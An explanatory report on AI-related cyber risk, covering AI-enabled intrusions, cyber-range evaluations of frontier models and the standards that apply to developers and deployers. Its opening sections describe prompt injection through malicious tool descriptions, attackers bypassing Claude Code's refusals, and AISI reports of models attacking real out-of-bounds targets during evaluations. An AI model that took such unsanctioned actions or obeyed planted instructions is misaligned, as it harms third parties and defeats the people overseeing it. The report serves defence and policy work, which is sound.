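# Cybersecurity standards for AI developers and deployers, and public warning of systemic AI-enabled cyberattacks

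## What AI changes about cyber risk

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from being read, altered, stolen or disabled by attackers. Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects it mostly through large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. A model that only answers questions can explain a software flaw to anyone who asks, while an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or other programs. Attackers began using agents against real organisations in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 cybersecurity agencies in several countries were dealing with the consequences.

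An AI developer is an organisation that trains or substantially modifies a model. An AI deployer puts an AI system to use in its own operations or products. A bank that buys an AI customer-service agent is a deployer, even if it has never trained a model. Large AI companies are usually both developers and deployers.

### Three kinds of risk

Attacks on AI systems are the risk closest to ordinary computer security. An attacker may steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in order to run it without its owner's controls. Other attackers mislead the model. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a web page, email or document so that the AI system reading it treats the text as an instruction. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising joint guidance from several governments' cybersecurity agencies, describes a variant in which the attacker publishes a malicious tool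 with a false and persuasive description, and an agent with wide permissions selects it and acts on it.

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, an AI system carries out or speeds up some steps of the attack. The victim does not have to use AI, and a town council with an unpatched mail server is as good a target as a software company.

An organisation's own AI agents can also do harm with no attacker involved. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, refers to recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real, out-of-bounds targets, although they were instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

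Real attacks can fall into more than one of these categories. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on detecting AI-run attacks, mention a September 2025 case known as s1ngularity, in which attackers hijacked their victims' own agents and used them to manage the theft of data. This was both an attack on AI systems and an attack carried out with AI. It is still useful to separate the categories because different people have to fix each problem. Securing model weights, for example, does not protect the town council's mail server.

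### How an intrusion proceeds

An intrusion takes several steps, and an attacker has to complete most of them before reaching anything of value. The first is reconnaissance, finding out which systems an organisation exposes to the internet and what software they run. The attacker then needs a way in, which is often a guessed or stolen password or a known flaw that the organisation has not yet patched. More rarely, the attacker has a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that has no fix when attackers begin to use it.

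An attacker usually starts with limited access, perhaps to one employee's account. The attacker then explores the internal network, gathers more credentials (passwords and digital keys), moves from machine to machine, and looks for privileged access, which is an administrator's power to change other people's accounts and settings. An attacker who intends to stay also sets up persistence, a way back in that survives a restart or a changed password. These steps all come before the attacker's actual goal, which is to copy data out, encrypt it for ransom, or disrupt equipment.

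Software has automated single stages of a cyberattack for decades. A scanner can check thousands of addresses overnight, but somebody has to read the output and decide what to try next. AI agents can take over much of that deciding. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), the individual techniques are old, but the ability to link them, automate them and repeat them across many targets is new. Humans still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation.

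The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for national cyber defence, uses the term "agentic offensive framework" (AOF) for software that directs AI agents through the stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) calls the agents "super intelligence (SI)" agents. Under an executive order, US federal agencies now use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so it does not indicate how capable the agents are.

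### Speed, scale, cost and skill

Preparing a sophisticated operation against a well-protected target now takes months, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, and keeping a foothold inside can take months more. AI agents working at machine speed could shorten both, which would reduce the time defenders have to notice the attack by the same amount. Agents could also pursue thousands of targets in parallel and tailor the attack to each. A human crew has to be selective because it can manage only a limited number of intrusions at once. Organisations that have relied on being too small to attract attackers would lose that protection.

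Cost and skill are harder to separate because skilled people have been the expensive part of a serious operation, which is why mostly states have run the most sophisticated ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect cheaper AI to let criminal groups run such operations, and to let individuals do what criminal groups do now. The FBI already sees something like this in ARTEX, the most widely reported AOF. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, quotes the FBI's assessment that the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once.

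Cyber risk depends heavily on who can obtain a capable model. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found them four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months. They are also much cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. AISI cautions that the finding does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that closed models made in the spring of 2026. If they do, a capability that a developer can still restrict may be widely available two or three seasons later.

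### What models can do in tests

AISI measured that spring jump on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that ends in full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 and completed a range modelled on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed.

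A large caveat is that the models began with access to the network. No defenders were watching, the usual defensive software was missing, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell how the model would fare against good defences.

But the tests may also understate what a determined attacker could achieve. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for an attempt adds roughly the same amount of progress through a range. The researchers saw no plateau, so any result obtained with a fixed amount of computing power is closer to the minimum a model can achieve than the maximum.

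AISI also tracks the "time horizon" of models, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the slower rate, task length grows a little under threefold in a year, and at the faster rate about sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on, and the two models solved nearly all of these.

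Part of the April caveat no longer applies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives its quickest run as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated $50 of computing. However, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that a member of the public would meet. There was still no security team defending the range, so it is not known how the models would perform against one.

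### What attackers have done

The first well-documented case dates from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. ChannelLife reports that a human operator picked and ranked the targets, and that the attackers bypassed the model's built-in refusals before handing over most of the intrusion work. AI agents automated 80–90% of the work in the operation. Only a few of the breaches succeeded, according to SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine*.

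A year later, a group used AI to target hundreds of organisations. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the group, which the company calls Storm-0940, used ARTEX from September onwards. ARTEX began as a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays somebody to try to break in and report the weak points. Its developer released it as open-source software in 2026, and a user can connect it to any AI model. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that in multiple cases the group went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Most of the targeting failed, but the group had so many targets that it still secured lasting access at many organisations.

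By November, CISA had responded to what it called "numerous" incidents involving AOFs at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but did not say how many. The US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture all disclosed breaches that autumn. The public record does not show which of these breaches, if any, were among the AI-enabled attacks.

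The closest available figures to a count of breaches come from the companies that victims call for help. Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about breaches in October, and many reported a rise of 30% to 100% compared with either a year earlier or the rest of 2026. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) lists the firms' individual answers.

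| Firm | October 2026 caseload | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | flat | October 2025 |

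These figures vary too widely for an average to mean much. They measure demand for particular firms, and a victim turned away by one will call another, so some of the growth may be the same company counted twice. The figures also don't separate AI-enabled attacks from the rest. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, told Reuters he was wary of the claim that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, since the extra volume at his firm was in minor intrusions. It seems safe to say that many responders had far more work in October than a year before, but any estimate of how much of it AI caused would be a guess.

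### Faster, or different in kind?

CISA judges from the autumn's events that AOFs increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the tactics attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. More organisations come under attack, and attackers try more paths against each.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to be harder to stop than older automated attacks. A worm copies itself from machine to machine, and a botnet is a group of hijacked machines under one controller. In both, every infected machine follows the same instructions, so one patch or one shared description of the malicious code can stop them all. An agent that adapts at each step lacks this weakness, because what defenders learn in one network may not hold in the next. It might also work inside a victim's network with little or no contact with its operators and send out only the few documents that matter, which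 would leave defenders without two of the traces they look for. In an early example, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented Russian state-sponsored malware in June 2025 that got its commands from a language model during the attack, instead of carrying them prewritten as ordinary malware does.

The disagreement is partly about timing, since CISA describes incidents it has handled and Mittelsteadt and colleagues are mostly forecasting. CISA's account better fits the incidents so far. Storm-0940 attacked the software company ConnectWise conspicuously, guessing passwords at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. But the models in AISI's December test found routes that nobody had planted. Amazon has also reported that Chinese hackers using another AOF, Cairn, apparently discovered a zero-day vulnerability while breaching universities in Asia. If that is right, not all the vulnerabilities are familiar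 ones. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says the activity is noisy enough for sophisticated defenders to catch now, but will likely become more targeted and harder to see. Established defences therefore still suit the attacks, but defenders have less time to apply them. Defences that depend on recognising an attacker from earlier attacks are the most likely to become less effective.

### When an attack is systemic

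An attack, or a set of linked attacks, is systemic if its harm spreads across many organisations or sectors through shared software, suppliers or methods. An attack with many victims is not systemic unless its harm spreads in this way.

Suppose fifty companies lose data in the same week. The headlines would look much the same whether or not the attacks had a common source, but the remedy would differ. If an attacker reached all fifty through stolen credentials for a backup service they share, the supplier can cut off that route for everyone by suspending the service. ConnectWise suspended several of its services after attackers used stolen credentials for its Cloud Backup product to reach the systems of customers who had installed it. If unconnected gangs instead found a different weak password at each company, all fifty companies have to be secured separately.

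Attacks that share a tool are hard to classify because the definition includes shared methods. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used the framework to speed up their existing work. If they all exploited the same flaw in the same product, the attacks would be linked under the definition, and one patch would weaken them all. If each group used the tool in its own way against its own targets, these were six separate campaigns that happened at the same time and had the same software supplier. Both patterns occurred in autumn 2026, so no single label fits the whole period.

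Unconnected attacks can still make each other's victims worse off when those victims need help from the same firm. Sygnia's chief executive says the firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. Those victims had nothing in common except that they had called Sygnia.

### Who has to act

AI developers hold the model weights and decide who may use their models and for what. They can also see misuse on their own services, which is how the September 2025 campaign was discovered. They lose this control and visibility when they release a model's weights publicly. AI deployers decide what their agents can access, and CISA advises them not to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

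Most of the organisations under attack are neither AI developers nor AI deployers, at least in the part of their business that the attacker reaches. Defending their networks still largely means patching, requiring strong authentication and limiting access, but doing so sooner. Suppliers such as ConnectWise carry more of this burden than others because their customers' security depends partly on theirs.

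Governments test models, set requirements, collect incident reports and can address the public. They also have a reason to combine the partial information that the others hold. Mittelsteadt and colleagues observe that attackers already spread their requests over several models and platforms, so no single observer has enough data to recognise the whole attack. In February 2026, researchers discovered a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers had used OpenAI's models together with Anthropic's, so neither company's logs alone would have contained the full operation.

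## Which standards apply, and how compliance is checked

The rules on the cyber risks of AI are spread across laws, technical standards, codes of practice, agency guidance and company policies, many of them still in draft. Which of these an organisation must follow depends on whether it develops or deploys AI, where it operates and what it has promised its customers.

A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can punish those who break it. Technical standards are lists of requirements, ideally specific enough for an outsider to check, and nobody has to follow one unless a law or contract refers to it. A code of practice describes the conduct that a government or an industry expects, usually without a penalty for falling short. Agency guidance is advice, and in the United States much of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which cannot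 fine anyone. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST issued in October with the National Security Agency and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. Company policies are rules that a firm writes for itself, such as the safety frameworks that the largest AI developers publish.

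Company policies and voluntary standards can become legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights, and to comply with that framework. This gives the company's policy legal force, at least in California. A contract can also make a voluntary standard binding.

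The easiest way to work out which standards apply is to start with the most binding documents and work down. For example, a bank that buys an AI customer-service agent must already follow its supervisors' security rules, which cover the agent like any other software. If the bank operates in the European Union, it also has to check whether the EU's AI Act regulates this use. Contracts come next, since a large customer or an insurer may require a particular certificate. After that, the bank is free to choose a voluntary framework, and it will usually do best to extend the one its security team already uses.

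### Duties in law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two main cybersecurity duties. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps keep a power grid safe, to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where relevant, they must address attacks listed in the article, including poisoned training data and inputs crafted to make a model err. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers must give these models, and the physical infrastructure they run on, an adequate level of cybersecurity protection. Neither article quantifies "appropriate" or "adequate".

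Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties, mainly to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. The bank's customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a model that scored its customers' credit would.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's power to fine these providers dates from 2 August 2026. The dates for high-risk systems are less settled. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most of them, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Guides to the Act give different dates depending on when they were written, so providers should check the consolidated legal text.

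The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

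- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

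These bills target frontier AI companies. Ordinary deployers, or a town council with an unpatched mail server, would still depend on existing security law and voluntary guidance.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is meant to fit AI into the security programmes that organisations already run. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which is voluntary and widely used. The framework has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. These are divided into 106 subcategories, each of which states a result, such as "Inventories of hardware managed by the organization are maintained", and leaves the method to the organisation.

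A profile applies the framework to a particular setting. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, goes through all 106 subcategories and notes what AI changes about each in three areas, called Secure, Defend and Thwart. Secure covers protecting the organisation's own AI systems, including their training data and suppliers. Defend covers using AI for defence, for instance to sort real threats from false alarms, and the risks of relying on it. Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI, so it matters even to an organisation that has no AI systems.

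None of these areas clearly covers harm that an organisation's own agents cause without an attacker. The draft mentions it briefly under Secure, where it notes that language models can act autonomously and are sometimes able to run code. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA partly fills this gap, but mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

For each area, every subcategory has a proposed priority of 1, 2 or 3. Organisations should usually address the 1s first and the 2s next. NIST calls the 3s "foundational", meaning that these outcomes still matter but may be less urgent. Megas and colleagues describe the rating as subjective and expect organisations to adjust it to their own circumstances.

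For example, the outcome ID.RA-01, under Identify, calls for an organisation to find, validate and record the vulnerabilities in its assets, and the draft rates it 1 in all three areas. Under Secure, the bank would add new classes of flaw to its records, such as inputs crafted to mislead its customer-service agent. Under Defend, it would do the same for any AI tools its security team uses, and would check recent threat reports to make sure its defences are current. Under Thwart, the bank has to find and fix flaws in its ordinary software faster than its earlier policy required, because AI-enabled attacks may exploit them sooner, but the draft does not specify how much faster.

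ID.RA-08, which covers handling vulnerability reports from outsiders, is rated 3 for Secure, 3 for Defend and 1 for Thwart, but the advice in all three columns is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Thwart's rating of 1 is higher only because attackers with AI can exploit a flaw faster and at greater scale. This agrees with CISA's view of the attacks in autumn 2026.

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026. Participants supported the project but asked for more on AI agents, more worked examples, guidance on testing, and a format they could filter, such as a spreadsheet. According to NIST, they also wanted enough detail to help with implementation, especially at smaller organisations, but not guidelines so specific that they would soon be out of date.

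NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* counts more than 1,400 written comments from 144 submissions, over half of them technical remarks on individual subcategories. Many readers also did not know what "standard cybersecurity practices" meant. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), circulated before a working session in April, defends the idea with the example of encrypting model weights, which it treats as no different from encrypting other stored data. Commenters replied that language models also face prompt attacks and theft of their weights, for which standard controls are not enough. They have a point, since encrypting stored data does not stop a malicious prompt. NIST would prefer to replace the phrase with a statement that it identified no AI-specific considerations, which is clearer but no stricter.

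Commenters also found the priority ratings unclear, and NIST now prefers to drop them. It argues that priorities vary between organisations such as hospitals and retailers, may conflict with those in other profiles, and quickly become outdated. It also worries that a manager could cite a low rating to refuse money for something an organisation badly needs. These are fair reasons, but security chiefs had earlier told NIST that they were busy and could benefit from prioritisation. Without the ratings, they would have to rank 106 outcomes themselves, which a large bank can do but a small council may well be unable to.

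The December 2025 text seems to be the latest draft. In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed nothing newer. NIST's roadmap includes an initial public draft, a third workshop and perhaps a second public draft before the final version. An organisation can use the existing text as a checklist, but building a compliance programme around its ratings would be unwise because they may be dropped.

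### From outcomes to controls

The profile does not specify how to achieve its outcomes. NIST lists security controls for that purpose in a separate catalogue, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use and many other organisations use voluntarily. A control is a concrete safeguard, such as limiting who can open a file or keeping a log of changes. An overlay is a set of controls selected and adapted for a particular use.

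NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS in October 2026 under the executive order on "super intelligence". Its most recent text, an annotated outline from January 2026, covers only predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts demand. Organisations that deploy agents therefore have no overlay text to apply yet.

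Two other NIST documents are changing. In November NIST opened a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, focused on agents, for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). On 9 December it released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, which covers the risks of AI in general (NIST, 2026). An organisation starting now will have to revise its work as these drafts become final.

### The UK code, the ETSI standard and ISO

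In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which it had planned from the start to turn into an international standard. It did so on the grounds that AI faces risks that other software does not, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had consulted on the plan beforehand, and 80% of the 123 responses supported it. Most responses came from organisations, including industry associations, so the figure is better evidence that industry accepted the plan than that the plan would improve security. Respondents also wanted help applying the code, so DSIT commissioned an implementation guide, which its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes.

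The code then went to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In April 2025 ETSI (2025) published a technical specification with 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. The items cover everything from the design of an AI system to the disposal of its data and models. In December ETSI issued a revised version as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports that national standards bodies had approved it by vote. DSIT has said it will update the UK code to match.

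The standard's 72 items make it easier to check against than the NIST profile, but an assessor also needs to know what evidence is enough for each item. According to Wired-Gov, ETSI was still developing its document on conformity assessment in January 2026.

Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, but not every European Standard has this status. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the harmonised standards for the Act. EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), the entry for ETSI's EN 304 223 in Estonia's national catalogue, lists no linked directive or regulation. A company can therefore follow the ETSI standard in full and still have to prove separately that it complies with the Act.

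The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, supply some of the common vocabulary. ETSI's standard, for example, uses the stages of an AI system's life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989. An organisation can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management, or the older ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. Certification shows that an organisation has a working process for finding and treating risks, but not that any particular model resists attack.

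| Document and issuer | Addressed to | Force | Status in December 2026 | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, EU | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models | Binding | General-purpose duties in force; high-risk date August 2026 as adopted, December 2027 or later as proposed | Conformity assessment; documents for regulators |
| Frontier AI act, California | Largest developers | Binding | In force | Published framework |
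| Three frontier AI bills, US Congress | Frontier developers | None yet | Pending | Government evaluations |
| Cyber AI Profile, NIST | Any organisation | Voluntary | Preliminary draft | No set method |
| Control overlays, NIST | AI users and developers | Guidance | Outline for predictive AI | Assessment of controls |
| Key practices, NIST, NSA and CISA | Developers and evaluators of capable agents | Voluntary | Published October 2026 | No set method |
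| Code of practice, UK government | AI developers and system operators | Voluntary | Published; update promised | Self-assessment |
| EN 304 223, ETSI | AI supply chain | Voluntary | Published December 2025 | Assessment method in development in January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, ISO and IEC | Any organisation | Voluntary | Published 2023 | Certificate from an outside body |

### How others can check

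In self-attestation, a supplier signs a statement that, for example, it fixes serious flaws within three days, and the bank accepts it. This costs little and works for thousands of suppliers at once, and the supplier knows its own systems better than any outside inspector. But the supplier also benefits from appearing to comply, so its statement is most reliable where a false one carries a penalty.

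An auditor would examine the supplier's records, interview staff and perhaps test some machines. There is little agreement on what such an audit should include for AI. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts where progress on AI security mattered most. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance, behind priorities that included sharing information about incidents and controlling what agents may do. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that Irregular could gain from the recommendations. RAND, the research organisation where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers check for bias. The middling rank is also only weak evidence that the paper was biased in favour of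 audits.

Certification adds a fixed standard and a certificate that other customers can rely on, which saves each of them from paying for an audit. But a certificate covers a system as it was when assessed, and AI systems change often. Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes to an AI system may introduce risks that nobody can know in advance. A certificate issued in March may therefore be little evidence that a model the supplier retrained in June is secure. The bank should also check which systems the certificate covers, because a supplier can obtain one for its head office and leave out the product it sells.

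Buyers can make any of these checks a condition of sale. Governments are the largest buyers, and the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to include that framework in contracts. This can change suppliers' behaviour without a new law covering the whole market. Small buyers have much less leverage, and a council that wants a popular AI product will generally have to accept the seller's terms.

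Liability applies after the damage, when a victim sues and a court decides whether the company took reasonable care. Companies that never sought a certificate can still be held liable, and following a recognised standard may help a defendant. But proving who caused the loss is difficult. In the ConnectWise attack, the intruders used one company's product and another developer's AI tool, so a customer who lost data would have several possible defendants and incomplete logs. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would simplify cases in which a developer's own model acts against a third party without instructions, but it would do little for victims of a human attacker.

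For most deployers, the realistic approach is to write contracts that require self-attestation from ordinary suppliers and an audit or certificate from the few whose failure would do serious damage.

### The case for and against voluntary standards

Practitioners can verify the complaint about overlap most easily. A deployer that works in Britain, the EU and the United States could reasonably consult every voluntary document in the table, and most of them recommend keeping an inventory, vetting suppliers and testing systems. Some of this repetition is harmless. NIST links each of the profile's outcomes to matching controls in SP 800-53, so one piece of evidence can serve for both. An organisation can do the same for the ETSI standard with a spreadsheet. The main burden is the staff time this takes, which is scarcest in small organisations.

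Slow drafting is a more serious problem. NIST published its concept paper for the profile in February 2025, and 21 months later it was still reviewing comments on a preliminary draft from December 2025. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would have grown about fivefold between that draft and mid-November 2026. Broad wording makes the delay less harmful, because advice to fix flaws faster still applies as attackers speed up. Agencies can also publish separate guidance on urgent matters, as the three US agencies did in October.

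But broad wording makes compliance harder to verify. For ID.RA-01, an auditor can confirm that a bank keeps a list of vulnerabilities. Two competent auditors could still disagree about whether the bank fixes them fast enough, because the draft sets no deadline. One commenter quoted by NIST suggested agreeing on minimum standards for areas such as monitoring data, agents' privileges and recovery tests. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues also wanted standards with measurable baselines. Such requirements would need regular revision, but a company would know whether it had met them.

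There is also little evidence that compliance prevents breaches. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. This is encouraging, but organisations that adopt the scheme were probably more careful to begin with, which would explain some of the difference. Cyber Essentials also consists of a few specific technical controls, so its results may not carry over to a framework of 106 outcomes. The AI-specific documents are too new or unfinished to have a comparable record.

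Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that if nobody yet knows which measures for AI work best, a legal requirement might lock in the wrong ones and push companies to spend money on paperwork. Flexible guidance also suits organisations that differ greatly in size and in how they use AI. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*, two industry groups support building on a framework that companies have already adopted. Practitioners' first reactions were more mixed, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some thought the draft profile fell short.

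The case for binding rules over flexible standards is strongest for frontier developers and widely shared suppliers, because one company's failure can harm many others. A retailer that ignores the NIST profile mostly endangers itself and its customers. A developer that loses the weights of a capable model, or a software supplier with thousands of clients whose security fails, passes much of the damage on to people who had no say in its security. Such companies have too little reason to pay for the protection that others need, and a voluntary standard does not change that. Binding rules also best suit measures that an outsider can test, such as how quickly a supplier fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

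## How developers protect models from theft and tampering

An AI developer cannot recall stolen weights, and a thief needs only suitable computers to use them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently. Tampering changes how the developer's own model behaves, and the developer may keep selling it without knowing about the change.

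To prevent theft or tampering, a developer first lists what it has to protect and from whom. It then chooses a level of security, puts the controls in place and pays people to try to defeat them.

### Assets and attackers

Weights are the easiest asset to guard because they are large and few people need to read the raw file. Researchers can query a model or train it further through software that doesn't let them copy it. Training data is harder to keep secret because much of it comes from the public web or commercial suppliers, so the main concern is usually that someone may have altered it. Source code is also harder to guard than weights because it is small enough to copy quickly and many engineers need it every day.

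The hardest asset to protect is the know-how behind a model, such as a training method that competitors have not discovered. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of this know-how. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each employee learns only the part of a method their work requires.

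Official guidance on protecting models began in November 2023, when the cybersecurity agencies of 18 countries endorsed the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. These cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. In July 2024 NIST published a profile of its Secure Software Development Framework for generative AI, with tasks such as checking training data for poisoning and protecting weights from unauthorised access. Both are still useful checklists, but neither specifies which attackers a given measure would stop. The UK's voluntary code and the ETSI standard came later.

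RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular updates |
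| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a dedicated system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
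| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. SL2 is not designed to stop attacks by the developer's own staff, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Developers can therefore treat the SL2 measures as settled practice, but those for SL5 are closer to an informed guess.

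RAND leaves the choice of level to the developer. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights gains nothing from keeping copies secret. SL3 looks like the minimum for a model that can take over a simulated company network by itself, as several did in AISI's tests, because criminal groups would have an obvious use for such a model. The right level may also rise over time, even if the model doesn't change. If AI lets criminals run operations that only states could run in 2024, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect, stopping criminals will require some of the measures in SL4.

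### Making the top level a standard

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a draft technical standard and a roadmap among the group's main products.

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and up to $1 billion to spend. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, and so far covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

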